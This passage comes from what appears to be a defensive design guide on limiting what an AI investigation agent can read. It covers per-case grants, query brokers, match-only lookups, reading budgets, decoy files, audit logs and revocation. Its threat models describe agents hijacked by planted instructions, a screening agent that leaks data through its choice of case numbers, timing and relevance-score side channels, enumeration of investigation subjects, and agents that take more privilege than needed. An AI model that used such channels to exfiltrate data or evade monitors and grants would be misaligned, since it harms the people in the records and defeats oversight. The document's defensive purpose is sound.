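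The obvious remedy is to fetch more candidates. According to Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, the number has to grow in proportion to how much of the index is off limits. For case 4821, 100 candidates would become 2 million, two-thirds of the whole index. They also examined building a separate index for each role, which took 5 to 15 times the storage because the roles shared so much data, whereas cases share far less. In their tests, comparing the question with every vector was faster than using an index for groups of fewer than about 3,000 vectors, so most cases would need no index of their own. Han and colleagues found filtering afterwards more efficient when a user may read most of the collection, but no per-case grant covers nearly that much.

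The choice of how to filter search results shouldn't depend on speed. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) timed a search of 50,000 documents restricted to one customer and one category. It took 0.46 milliseconds when one database did everything and 1.77 milliseconds when a program merged results from two tables. Arceo and Narsing's complete permission check added about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds to answer.

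| When the filter runs | Leakage | Missed results |
|---|---|---|
| Before ranking | None, if the labels are current | None, if the engine compares every passage in the case |
| After ranking | Forbidden passages leave the store, and one bug can pass them to the model | Nearly everything, for a small case in a large index |
| After the model has answered | The model has already read the forbidden passages | None |

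Some organizations have a second model remove secrets from the finished answer. In *Contextual Candour* (2026), a small model instructed on what to disclose leaked in 46.5% of cases on one test set. A second pass by the same model reduced this to 33.8%, and a pass by the stronger GPT-5.1 reduced it to 10.4%. Blocking copied text doesn't prevent all leaks either. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a guard that completely stopped a model from copying runs of 20 tokens, but an attacker who could ask three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

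### Permissions that change after indexing

Labels in an index are copies that can go out of date. If a lawyer marks a memo as privileged on Tuesday and the index updates overnight, the agent can still find the memo for the rest of the day. Even an immediate update may not be enough. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) tested this on Milvus Lite, a small version of a widely used vector database. Right after the experimenters hid some items, filtering inside the index still returned them in about 29% to 48% of probes, while filtering after the search returned none of them.

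This is why step 5 includes a second check. The filter inside the index finds the right passages, and the later check catches any whose permissions have just changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends using both, along with a separate store for the most sensitive records. In the invented organization, that store would hold the lawyers' memos.

Deletion has a similar gap because many indexes only mark a vector as deleted. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker could turn these leftover vectors back into text until someone rebuilt the index. The attacker needs the index files, not just the search box. An organization that has to erase or seal a case should still rebuild the index after deleting the documents.

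### Raw queries and shared caches

A filter in the search service doesn't restrict an agent that can query the database directly. For example, the agent in Lightdash, a data-analysis product, normally gets data through a layer that applies each user's row and column limits. Those limits no longer apply if someone turns on raw SQL mode, which lets the agent write its own database queries. An administrator can restrict these queries to certain schemas (groups of tables), but not to particular tables or rows. Lightdash describes restricting the database credential as the stronger control.

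A field that an administrator marks "hidden" disappears from the menus, but the agent can still query it. When employees reach the agent through Slack, it uses its creator's permissions by default, which makes it a confused deputy unless an administrator changes the setting.

Telling the model to add the right limits to its own queries is unreliable. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tested this in a small trial on five databases, giving models rules about which rows a role could read. DeepSeek-Coder had a violation rate of 50.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a violation rate of 2.8% but was too restrictive in 9.9% of cases. Row-level security in the database avoids both kinds of error if it is set up correctly.

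A cache can expose results that a correct filter would block. To save time, a search service may store the answer to a question and reuse it when someone repeats the question. If the service files answers by wording alone, an agent on one case can receive results fetched for another. The service should file each answer under the grant as well as the question, and delete it when the grant ends. Xu and colleagues use one service for both caching and access control in OpenAI's data agent, which makes this mix-up easier to avoid.

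*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that if callers with different permissions get identical answers, the index lets them bypass those permissions. To check an investigation agent for this, a tester can plant a distinctive sentence in one case and search for it using a grant for another case.

### Memory and transcripts

An agent that saves transcripts of its work builds up a second collection of case material, because each transcript quotes the records the agent read. CLUE's transcripts are becoming searchable, and 36 sessions a day produce about 13,000 transcripts a year. If an agent with a narrow grant can also search that archive, it could read the most incriminating parts of every past case, already selected and explained.

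Designers of agent memory have paid little attention to this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them later. *MemArena* (2026) tested memory systems with questions whose answers the user had no right to know. When the systems did not reveal an answer, it was because they had failed to find it, not because they had applied a permission, so better memory would have made them leak more.

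The simplest safeguard is to store an agent's memory and transcripts with the case and require the same grant to read them. What the agent learned about doing the job, such as which log contains failed logins, can go into a shared memory after someone has checked that it names nobody.

Where cases do need to share a memory, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) offers a stricter design, made for personal assistants that talk to several people. The system labels each item with the people who were present when it learned it, and shows the item to the model only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list. If it can't tell who is present, it uses only public items. In tests on 10,000 invented histories, no forbidden item entered any of 200,000 prompts, whereas unrestricted memory put one in 82% of its prompts. The restricted memory was also better at finding what people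 were entitled to see, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. The guarantee holds only if the system identifies people correctly and checks every route into the model.

### What a summary inherits

Suppose the agent writes a summary that draws on case 4821, which Dana and Lee may read, and another case, which Lee and Omar may read. Only Lee may read both cases, so only Lee should be able to open the summary. Liu applies this rule, limiting access to people who may read every source, whenever the system can't split the material by audience. If the system can split it, it writes a separate summary for each audience, which is usually more useful to investigators. If the system doesn't know where some of the material came from, it stores no summary. A person can still release a particular summary to someone else, but that permission doesn't cover anything the agent later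 derives from it.

A summary's sources should include everything in the model's prompt when it wrote the summary, not only the records the summary cites. A model can repeat a detail without citing it, and nobody can reliably tell afterwards which passages influenced a sentence.

Inherited restrictions can still be too weak, because a combination of records can be more sensitive than any one of them. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore calls for separate rules about combining records. It also calls for tracing everything derived from an improper read, so that an organization that discovers such a read can find the affected summaries.

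### Query brokers

Much of the evidence in an investigation is in tables, where the agent may need one column or one number and not the whole record. A query broker is a program that accepts only certain forms of question and writes the database query itself. The invented organization's query broker might offer these:

| Question | What the agent supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in history | A person in the case and a time range | Up to 200 rows with time, city and result, and a masked device number |
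| Spread of a message | A message in the case | The number of recipients |
| Calls in common | Two people in the case | Masked phone numbers that both called |

Masking replaces a value with a code. If the broker always uses the same code for the same phone number, the agent can see that two people called one number without learning what it is. The codes should depend on a secret key. Otherwise, anyone could compute the code for every possible phone number and find which number matches a given code. Using a different key for each case also prevents someone from joining masked records across cases.

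*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three checks that a query broker should make outside the model: whether the user may ask about this person or company, whether the user may use this source, and which fields to mask. The first check has to come early because if an agent searches for "J. Smith" and the broker returns a list of five people to choose from, the list itself may reveal that one of them has a file.

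Counts reveal less than rows, but they can still expose facts about one person. If a message had 412 recipients, and 411 when the agent excludes Dana, then Dana received it. Query brokers can refuse such narrow comparisons or round small numbers. Lightdash has a setting that gives its agent row counts and column names but no rows. The company warns that the agent may then state figures it has never seen, so the setting suits an agent that prepares charts for a person better than one that must reach a verdict.

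Fixed forms work best when investigations are similar. An investigator following an unfamiliar attack will want to ask a question that no form covers, and an agent limited to the forms may drop a lead it could have followed by writing its own database query. Row-level security lets the agent write its own queries within its case, so the forms are most valuable for data outside the case.

### Match-only lookup

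Narrow access hinders an investigation most when the evidence is a link between cases, such as two apparent spam reports with the same sender. An agent can spot that link if it learns that the sender appears in the other report, without reading the report itself.

A match-only lookup is a search across all cases that says whether a match exists without showing its content. EU law has used the idea for years. Europol, the EU's police agency, stores information supplied by national police forces and others. Article 21 of the Europol Regulation lets Eurojust, which coordinates prosecutors, and OLAF, the anti-fraud office, check whether Europol holds information on a suspect. Their access is indirect, on a "hit/no hit" basis, and subject to any restrictions the supplier has set. If there is a hit, Europol starts a procedure for sharing the information, and the supplier decides whether Europol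 can share it.

The indexing program can extract identifiers from every case, such as sender addresses, attachment fingerprints and web domains, and store them in a separate list with their case numbers. The agent on case 4821 submits the sender's address to a lookup service and learns that it matches an address in another case. The agent reports the match and leaves the spam verdict open, while someone responsible for the other case decides whether to let the agent read further. Like the access broker, the lookup service needs no language model, so planted instructions can't hijack it.

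Some cases are so secret that a search must not reveal even that a match exists. The service can answer "no match" and quietly alert the investigator in charge of the secret case that another team has come across the same address. That investigator has to respond, because the agent that searched may close its own case based on the false answer.

Exact matching also misses a careful attacker who sends each department's email from a new address with a new attachment, even though a person who read two of the emails would immediately recognize the similar wording.

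### A screening agent and a reading agent

Finding that kind of resemblance requires read access to every case. The organization can give the job to a separate screening agent, which receives a description of the current case, searches all the others and may output only case numbers. A second agent, with a per-case grant, does the investigating. It can request access to a case that the screening agent names, but having the case number does not give it access.

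Ordinary code has to enforce the output rule by accepting only a short list of existing case numbers and discarding everything else. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related division for personal assistants. One long-lived agent keeps the user's private information, and a new agent handles each task with only the data it needs, then disappears. A fixed program checks the format of every message to and from the outside world. The long-lived agent never deals directly with outsiders, so it is safer than a screening agent, which reads the text of every phishing email the organization has ever received.

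So the organization should assume that someone will hijack the screening agent, and calculate how much information it could leak. Picking five cases from 20,000 allows about 2.7 × 10^19 combinations, or 64 bits, enough to encode eight characters of text. A hijacked screening agent could in principle spell out a short password through its choice of cases, if the attacker could see the list. Limiting the output to one case number reduces this to 14 bits, less than two characters. If the agent returns several cases, code should sort them, since their order could also carry information. These amounts are tiny compared with the 150 documents a hijacked reading agent can open, but they add up if the attacker can run the screening agent many times.

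Even with the split, someone who steals the screening agent's credential or takes over its host can reach all 3 million documents. The screening agent should run on its own machine, with no internet connection and no tools except search. For many organizations, match-only lookup is a better choice because it finds the simpler links without creating another broad account.

Agents with narrow read access are still largely untested. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to give its helper agents narrower access. In one task, a dispute over a land boundary, one helper read satellite images, another read survey measurements and a third read the legal definition, and the main agent still completed the task. But those helpers reported their findings in full, whereas a screening agent can't explain why it chose a case. The reading agent, or a person, has to decide whether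 to pursue the case with only a number to go on.

### What repeated lookups reveal

If the lookup accepts people's names, a hit reveals that that person is under investigation. An intruder who looked up all 5,000 employees at 10 lookups per second would have the complete list of subjects in a little over eight minutes.

This is faster if the service accepts the beginning of a name or an alphabetical range. The intruder can ask whether any subject is in the first half of the staff list, then keep halving whichever part contains one. Thirteen rounds are enough to find one subject among 5,000 staff.

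Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, recovered hidden records from a database by timing searches. They set up a PostgreSQL hospital database with a million invented patients and used row-level security to let each doctor see only the patients of one clinic. For speed, PostgreSQL sometimes searches all the rows and removes the forbidden ones afterwards. The doctor gets an empty result whether a search matches only hidden patients or nobody at all, but the search takes slightly longer if it matches a hidden patient. By timing searches over ever-narrower ranges, they recovered 99.99% of the social security numbers in two and a half hours. In a further test on 100,000 patients, they matched every patient's social security number, postcode and age in little more than an hour.

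The researchers tested the attack under favorable conditions, including a direct connection and data that fitted in memory, and it was much less accurate with a simpler form of the security rule. They fixed the hospital database by building each index so that it began with the clinic's number and rewriting the rule so that the database could use that index. The attacker's guesses were then no better than chance, though neither change worked alone. An organization that uses row-level security for cases should try the same two changes, with indexes that begin with the case number, and time some searches to see whether they worked.

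A search engine's relevance scores can reveal words in documents the user can't see. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used search engines, give a word less weight the more documents contain it, and they count hidden documents too. An attacker can add one document containing a person's name and another containing a random string, then search for each. If the name scores lower, it appears in a hidden document. Anyone who can email the organization may be able to add a document. The agent therefore shouldn't receive scores, and sensitive cases need their own index.

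Even error messages can reveal which files exist, if the service returns "access denied" for a file that exists and "not found" for one that doesn't. The service should give the same reply in both cases, worded so that the agent still reports that it may lack access to some evidence.

The most effective way to limit the lookup service is to restrict what the agent may look up. A match on an attachment's fingerprint links two cases without naming anyone, so agents working on any case can be allowed to look up technical identifiers, while looking up a name can require an investigator's request. The service should accept only complete values, with no ranges or partial names, and take the same time to answer whether or not there is a match. It can also require that the identifier already appear in the current case, in a field that a trusted system recorded.

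A lookup budget for each case slows down anyone compiling a list. With 20 lookups per case and 36 cases a day, an attacker on the agent's host would need about a week to try all 5,000 employees. But a budget can't protect one particular person because, as Espiritu and Cash point out about limits on query rates, an attacker who already has a target needs very few queries. A suspect who wants to know whether there is an investigation needs only one lookup, so searches for names in the most secret cases should never return a hit to an agent.

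## Letting the agent go beyond its case

A match-only lookup can show the agent that a related record exists, but the agent still needs a way to read it. Suppose the sign-in logs in case 4821 show that someone signed in to a recipient's account from an unfamiliar network address. A lookup finds the same address in case 3977, a phishing case that closed eight months ago. The agent can't read what that investigation found. It also can't see who else signed in from the address, because its grant covers only the sign-ins of people who received the message.

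The evidence in a case like this often points to records outside it. If the access broker denies every request for those records, the agent will close cases it should have pursued. But if the broker grants every request, a hijacked agent can gradually read the whole archive.

### Rules, approvals and emergencies

The broker can widen some grants automatically, under a rule written in advance. In phishing cases, for example, a rule might let the agent read one day of sign-in records for any IP address used to sign in to a recipient's account. Automatic widening suits requests where software can verify that the records are connected to the case and the records reveal little about anyone.

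More sensitive requests should go to a person. The agent can follow other leads while it waits. If nobody answers, it should leave the case open and list the record it couldn't read, since a verdict of "false alarm" would hide the fact that the record was never checked.

Emergency access, often called break-glass access, is a logged override that opens normally restricted data and is reviewed afterwards. It makes sense when a delay would do more harm than an improper read, for instance while an intruder is copying files. Only a signed-in investigator should be able to use it, because an agent that could declare its own emergencies would in effect have standing access to everything behind the override.

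The invented organization could divide requests like this:

| What the agent asks to read | If the investigation can wait | If waiting would do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Technical records, such as one day's sign-ins from one address | The broker opens them by rule | The same |
| An ordinary case with a verified link | The broker opens up to three by rule, then an investigator decides | The same, with an investigator on call |
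| A named employee's email, or an HR case | The investigator in charge decides | An investigator uses emergency access, and a colleague reviews it the next day |
| An informant's file, or a secret case | The person responsible for the file decides | That person or a deputy reads it and passes on what the team needs |
| Lawyers' memos | The broker refuses | The broker refuses |

Urgency matters less than sensitivity in this table because the rules in the top rows already take effect immediately. Widening changes only the case scope, so if Dana asked for the investigation but isn't allowed to read case 3977, someone who is allowed to read it has to take over that lead.

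### A hospital where the exception became routine

Hospitals need emergency access because doctors may have to treat patients whose records they can't normally open. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital's electronic patient records. The system relied heavily on an exception mechanism for staff whose needs didn't fit the expected pattern. They concluded that its uses were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions."

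Allowing overrides and reviewing them later protects records only if someone can do the reviews. The Norwegian thesis *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* simulated a hospital where staff could extend their own access. It found that a large hospital could not feasibly audit every extension, and that auditing even a few percent would be a very large job.

According to the thesis, different rules for ordinary access should save the time staff spent unblocking information they needed for everyday work. If people need an override for everyday work, the normal grant is too narrow. An organization can therefore decide how many emergency overrides its reviewers can examine in full each week. If there are more than that, the organization should find the recurring requests and add them to the broker's table.

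### How the FBI's searches fell

The FBI had the opposite experience with its Section 702 searches for information about Americans. These are the official counts, with the main changes to the rules in each year:

| Year to the end of November | Search terms about Americans | What changed during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user opts in. Lawyers approve batches of 100 or more. Users type a reason instead of picking one from a menu. |
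| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials approve searches about politicians |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Repeated careless searches bring escalating penalties |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A supervisor or lawyer approves every search about an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No comparable change |

The last three figures are from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The 2022 figure is from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, and the 2021 figure is from The Record.

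The FBI also changed its counting method, starting with its 2022 figures, to count each search term once, however many times its staff use it. An encyclopedia article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, gives earlier official counts of 3.4 million for 2021 and about 204,000 for 2022, a fall of 94%. The figures in the table fall by 96% over the same period, so the new method explains very little of the drop. The count can still be too high, because if one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50.

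Searches fell most after the FBI changed the default in the summer of 2021. Until then, its systems searched Section 702 data unless the user excluded it, so many people searched the data without knowing it. Officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the FBI had designed the systems this way so that staff wouldn't miss a threat. Stopping those searches probably did little harm to investigations, though several reforms took effect together and nobody can separate their effects.

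FBI auditors also found that the share of sampled searches meeting the legal standard rose from 82% in the year to March 2021 to 96% in the nine months to March 2022. The later sample was smaller, and both samples included searches under other surveillance powers. The equivalent default for an investigation agent is a search tool that covers only the current case, so the agent must make a separate request to read anything else.

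The effect of the 2024 approval rule is harder to judge. The count fell by another 90% that year, perhaps partly because searches were skipped, as officials had feared. ODNI attributes the low numbers partly to "individual caution". According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), the law's supporters and critics can't agree on what the figures show.

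FBI staff may run a batch of searches without prior approval in an emergency, but ODNI reports that they never did so in 2025. They also ran no searches under a separate exception for threats to life. *Section 702 By the Numbers* says that two offices review every search about an American. They can keep up because 7,413 terms a year is about 20 a day. The hospital in the Norwegian simulation could not have kept up with that kind of review.

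Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing court orders remain in force until they expire, and the lapsed law still governs them. Sledge reported on November 20 in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were then pushing for renewal before the new Congress, while privacy advocates wanted major reforms first, such as a warrant requirement.

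### Reasons the broker can check

Doctors and FBI analysts work slowly and can lose their jobs for snooping. An agent can send hundreds of requests in the time an analyst takes to type one, and the threat of being fired doesn't deter it. It may also be following an attacker's instructions in text it has just read.

The FBI moved from menus to typed reasons because a court doubted that picking a reason from a list showed why a search was justified. Typing out the facts makes a person think about whether they have any. An agent can write a persuasive reason for anything, so it should instead fill in a form that points to evidence:

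```
case:      4821
request:   read case 3977
link:      network address 203.0.113.9
evidence:  sign-in record 77310, field "source address"
```

The broker then looks up record 77310 itself. It checks that the record falls within the current grant and contains the address, and that the login system recorded that address from the connection. It also checks that case 3977 contains the same address in a field that is equally hard to fake. Ordinary code can do all of this. The agent can add an explanation for the log, but the broker ignores it.

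The choice of field matters because outsiders can easily fake user names and sender addresses, but to put a network address in a sign-in record, an attacker normally has to connect from that address or through a machine that uses it.

Even a real link can connect unrelated cases. Thousands of people may share the address of a mobile network or a privacy service, and an attacker could deliberately create a link to another case by using the same service as its suspect. The broker could refuse to automatically open cases linked by an address that appears in more than, say, 20 cases.

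Some good leads won't fit the form, such as two emails that are alike only in their wording. Requests based on those leads have to go to a person.

### Keeping approvals meaningful

People who approve many requests can stop reading them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but if people approve nearly everything, there is a good chance they will approve an attacker's request too.

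The invented organization opens 36 cases a day. If each led to three linked cases and a person had to approve every one, that would make 108 decisions a day, or one every 13 minutes around the clock. If the broker handled the routine links and one case in ten needed a person's decision, there would be three or four decisions a day, few enough for someone to look into each.

The approver also needs a trustworthy description of the request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends building it from facts the credential issuer already holds, because planted text can control the agent's description. For case 3977, the broker's notice could give the type of each case, the address they share, the record that proves it, and the number of linked cases the agent has already opened. Requests that arrive close together should appear as one decision, because an approver could easily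 approve 20 separate requests without noticing the pattern but would probably question one request for 20 cases.

Who approves a request also matters. After the 2024 law, the FBI let only lawyers approve searches about Americans, although the law also allowed supervisors to do so. Compliance improved, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports that the FBI has decided not to let supervisors approve these searches for now. A supervisor who wants a case closed quickly has a reason to say yes, so an organization should give the most sensitive decisions to someone outside the investigation.

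### Agents that take more than they need

Many agents ask for more than they need, which adds to the requests that must be judged. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tested 11 agents across 544 scenarios. Six of them chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less powerful one would have been enough. Choosing a tool differs slightly from requesting a case file, but expecting more restraint with case files would be optimistic. When an agent asks for a whole case to check one address, the broker should first offer the records containing that address.

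The paper's own proposal, elastic least privilege, is to put a price on access and show it to the agent. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, up to a limit that its owner sets. While it holds the extra permissions, it pays for them by the minute from a budget that slowly refills:

cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions

Here w is the power of a permission, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings. The factor h rises when the agent has made many recent requests. The factor s rises as the session nears a forbidden combination, such as having untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out at the same time. If the session has one of these, s is 1.5, and if it has two, s is 3. The system always refuses a request that would add the third.

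The paper works through an attack on a coding agent with a budget of 600 units that refills by 5 units a minute. While summarizing public bug reports, the agent reads planted instructions to collect its user's private code and publish it. It begins requesting one private code repository a minute. The first uses 3 × 1.16 × 1, or about 3.5 units a minute. By the eighth, the burst of requests has raised h to 2.97 and total use to 49.3 units a minute, and the agent doesn't have enough budget for a ninth. The owner then receives a single notice that an agent summarizing bug reports is asking for 22 private repositories. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses all eight. It never gets permission to publish, even after losing them, because the session has already read private data.

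These figures come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea, and the proposal is still untested. Models might ignore the prices, or save their budget by skipping work the task requires, much as FBI officials feared their staff were skipping searches. People with an access budget tend to conserve it because overspending invites an audit, but the risk of an audit gives an agent no reason to hold back, so software has to enforce the limit.

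Charging by the minute would do little to protect investigation records, because an intruder can read a whole case in 15 seconds. The hijacked agent in the example had access to each repository for 11 to 18 minutes. The paper acknowledges that a disclosure can happen in seconds, and recommends either banning access when its misuse can't be undone or requiring approval for each use. Charging an investigation agent for each case it opens would be better.

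The ban on combinations is more useful. An agent that handles phishing reports reads strangers' text and sensitive records in nearly every case, so the ban would stop it from obtaining a tool that sends data outside the organization. The ban would last until the session ended and the system discarded everything the agent had read.

Elastic least privilege also offers a way to avoid what happened at the Norwegian hospital. An audit proposes that the owner add a permission to the normal grant if agents borrow it in a large share of recent tasks, and remove permissions that nobody uses. If 40 of the last 50 phishing cases needed sign-in records for an unfamiliar address, the invented organization should probably add those records to its table for phishing cases. The owner still has to review the full set of permissions from time to time, because reasonable additions can gradually recreate the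 broad account.

### How much widening adds to the exposure

With one grant per case, an attacker on the agent's host could read 360 cases in ten days, or 1.8% of the invented organization's documents. If each case can open three linked cases, the attacker can read up to four times as much:

360 cases × 4 × 150 documents = 216,000 documents, or 7.2%

The true figure would be lower if some cases led to the same old file or had no verifiable links. For a single hijacked session, the limit rises from 150 documents to 600. Both are still small shares of what the broad account exposes.

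But an attacker would look for links to the most valuable cases rather than take extra documents at random, so the rules about sensitive files matter more than one would expect from the percentage. The 7.2% also depends on the broker opening no informants' files or HR cases without a person's approval.

The limit of three has to apply to the original case and all the cases opened from it, taken together. If each linked case could open three more, the agent could reach 4 cases after one round, 13 after two and 40 after three. With no overlap, nine rounds would cover all 20,000. The broker should therefore count every widening against case 4821, including one that starts from a record in case 3977, and end all the linked grants when case 4821 closes.

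An attacker could also use the limit to delay the case by planting three worthless links for the agent to follow first. The agent would then need a person's approval to follow the real lead, but an investigator would see from the notice that the agent had already opened three files and found nothing.

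## Limiting bulk reading and cutting off a compromised agent

Per-case grants limit which documents an intruder can reach. The number of those documents the intruder reads depends on how fast they can be read and how soon someone stops the agent. If the intruder controls only a session, the harm also depends on what the agent can send out.

### Reading budgets

A reading budget caps how many documents an agent may open in one case or one day. The simplest way to set it is to base it on past use. Suppose the invented organization's agent opens 40 documents in an average case and no more than 120 in 99% of cases. A budget of 120 would interrupt one legitimate case in 100, or about one every three days. When the agent reaches the budget, it should pause and leave the case open until an investigator decides whether it may continue.

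In a case with 150 documents, this budget lets a hijacked session read all but 30. It protects far more documents once the broker has opened three linked cases, because without the budget the session could read 600.

A daily budget works the same way. At 36 cases a day, the agent opens about 1,440 documents, and if it opens fewer than 2,000 on 99% of days, the organization can set the cap at that number. An attacker on the agent's host for ten days could then read at most 20,000 documents, compared with 54,000 under the grants alone.

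A patient intruder can stay under the daily cap. Someone who adds 500 reads a day to the agent's usual 1,440 never reaches 2,000, and after 90 days has opened 45,000 extra documents without setting off an alarm. A second cap over a longer period leaves fewer spare reads, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. The daily cap leaves 560 spare reads a day, or 16,800 over 30 days. If the daily totals vary independently, a 30-day cap set at the same percentile leaves only about 3,100. A real surge in attacks would also push the agent's legitimate reads over the 30-day cap, so someone has to be able to raise it.

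Even 3,100 documents are enough for an intruder who wants 50 informants' files. Those files need a separate read limit, perhaps one or two a day.

The data store should count documents returned rather than requests, since a single request can return thousands. If several helper agents work on a case in parallel, as CLUE's do, they must share one budget, and the store must deduct each read before it returns the document. Otherwise ten helpers could each see ten reads remaining and together make 100. The agent's credential should not allow bulk export. A person should approve any increase in the budget, because if software recalculates it every month from recent use, an intruder can raise it by gradually reading more.

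### Permitted reads that add up

An agent can stay within every budget and still piece together information that nobody approved it to have. One case might contain a staff rota, another a payment to an unnamed informant, and a third a note that the informant works nights. Each read is legitimate, but the three records together could identify the informant.

Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, in which someone works out a protected figure from queries that each look harmless. They rated ten families of security mechanisms against seven requirements for agent authorization. Limiting aggregation was the only requirement that no family fully met, and eight of the ten did not meet it at all. The ratings cover only the work they reviewed, so an unpublished system might do better. Surapani and colleagues mention query budgets, tracking where data came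 from, and requiring approval for sensitive conclusions as possible directions.

A reading budget limits aggregation only crudely, because it counts documents without measuring what they reveal together. Counting the different people whose records the agent opens is a better measure. A phishing case with five recipients should involve few other people, so someone should review a session that has opened records on about 60 people, even if it opened only one record for each. The organization should also start every case in a fresh session, so that the model can't combine what it read in one case with what it reads in the next. Reviewing an agent's permissions together can reveal some dangerous combinations in advance.

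### Decoy case files

Budgets miss an agent that reads slowly, but decoys can catch it. A decoy is an invented case file that no real inquiry has a reason to open. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of decoys against AI agents, explains that when a system has no production purpose, any interaction with it is suspect. A case system can hold all the main kinds of planted data that *PHANTOM* (2026) lists: fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials.

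Decoys work best among the files an intruder most wants. If five of 50 informants' files are fake, an intruder who opens ten at random, however slowly, has a 69% chance of opening at least one decoy.

An agent with a per-case grant can't open a decoy case, so the broker should raise the alarm when the agent asks to widen its grant to one. The organization can also put an invented employee on its staff list, and anyone who looks up all 5,000 names to find out who is under investigation will look up that one too. Decoys are especially useful against someone who steals the screening agent's credential, which can open every case. They don't help against an attacker on the host who reads only the cases the agent is already working on.

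Some decoy documents raise an alarm by contacting a server when someone opens them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, a 2026 paper on marked documents, notes that this fails when a service strips out active content, which typically happens before a language model reads a file. Triggering the alarm from the data store's own log is more reliable.

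Attackers may also recognize a decoy. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots, which are decoy computer systems, in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the signs to look for, and in 19% without that list. A decoy case file may be easier to disguise, but one that nobody has edited for two years would still stand out. *Optional Traps* notes that few studies have compared a system with decoys to an equally well-protected one without them, so it is unclear how much decoys help.

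### Alerts and automatic suspension

The organization can also set an alert for reads unrelated to the case's subjects. Grants already block most of these reads, so the refused requests are worth monitoring. If an agent on case 4821 asks for the sign-ins of the chief executive, who never received the email, it has either found a lead or strayed from the case. One such request may be harmless, but a series of them about different people should alert an investigator. Where a grant covers a shared machine, such as a mail server, the store will allow unrelated reads, so the alert has to compare the person named in each query with the people in the case.

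Alerts shorten an intrusion only if they trigger a response. If nobody responds to an alert about an account with broad access until the morning shift eight hours later, an intruder reading 10 documents a second can take 288,000. Software should therefore suspend an agent's session as soon as the agent requests a decoy. It shouldn't shut down every agent over one alarm, because an attacker who learned a decoy's number could then disable the organization's investigations by sending a single email that prompts an agent to request it.

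### What the log has to record

An alert about unrelated reads needs a log that ties each read to an agent, a person and a case. An entry could look like this:

```
time:       2026-12-04 02:14:09 UTC
agent:      phishing-triage
for:        nobody (started by alert)
case:       4821
grant:      90417, sign-in logs, 5 people
action:     read, 1 record
record:     sign-in 77310
about:      employee 2206
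decision:   allowed
session:    5528
```

Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the time and any user it acted for. It also recommends a shared identifier, here the session number, that links the agent's request to what each later system did with it. The number of records matters for budgets, and the "about" field makes it possible to count people. As with search, the store should take the case number from the credential.

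Microsoft points out that logging only the model's answer is useless for working out what happened, because it omits the tool calls and access decisions. The agent also must not be able to edit the log. Surapani and colleagues suggest storage that only accepts additions, with each entry containing a fingerprint of the one before so that deletions can be detected. They warn that a full log is itself a target, so it should hold record numbers, not the records' contents.

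Many organizations couldn't produce such an entry today. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. About three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation without anyone checking its work.

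### Cutting the agent off

When an alarm turns out to be real, the obvious response is to disable the agent's account. That usually prevents new logins, but tokens that the agent already holds may continue to work. A complete revocation takes more steps:

1. Block the agent's host from sending anything outside the organization, so that no more data leaves while the other steps proceed.
2. Disable the account and tell the access broker to stop issuing and renewing grants for it.
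3. Delete the agent's live grants, which cuts it off from any store that checks them at every read.
4. Revoke the agent's tokens at the authorization server, including refresh tokens and any it obtained through token exchange.
5. Block the agent at every store that accepts tokens without consulting the server. In AWS, an administrator can add a rule to the role that refuses all sessions issued before a given time.
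6. Stop work already under way, such as scheduled queries, exports and helper agents.

The fourth step can fail unnoticed, because revoking a token doesn't always revoke the tokens the agent obtained in exchange for it. Whether it does depends on the product, according to *ResidualAuth* (2026). Vault, a widely used credential store, normally revokes the tokens created from a parent token when the parent is revoked, but it also allows "orphan" tokens that have no parent.

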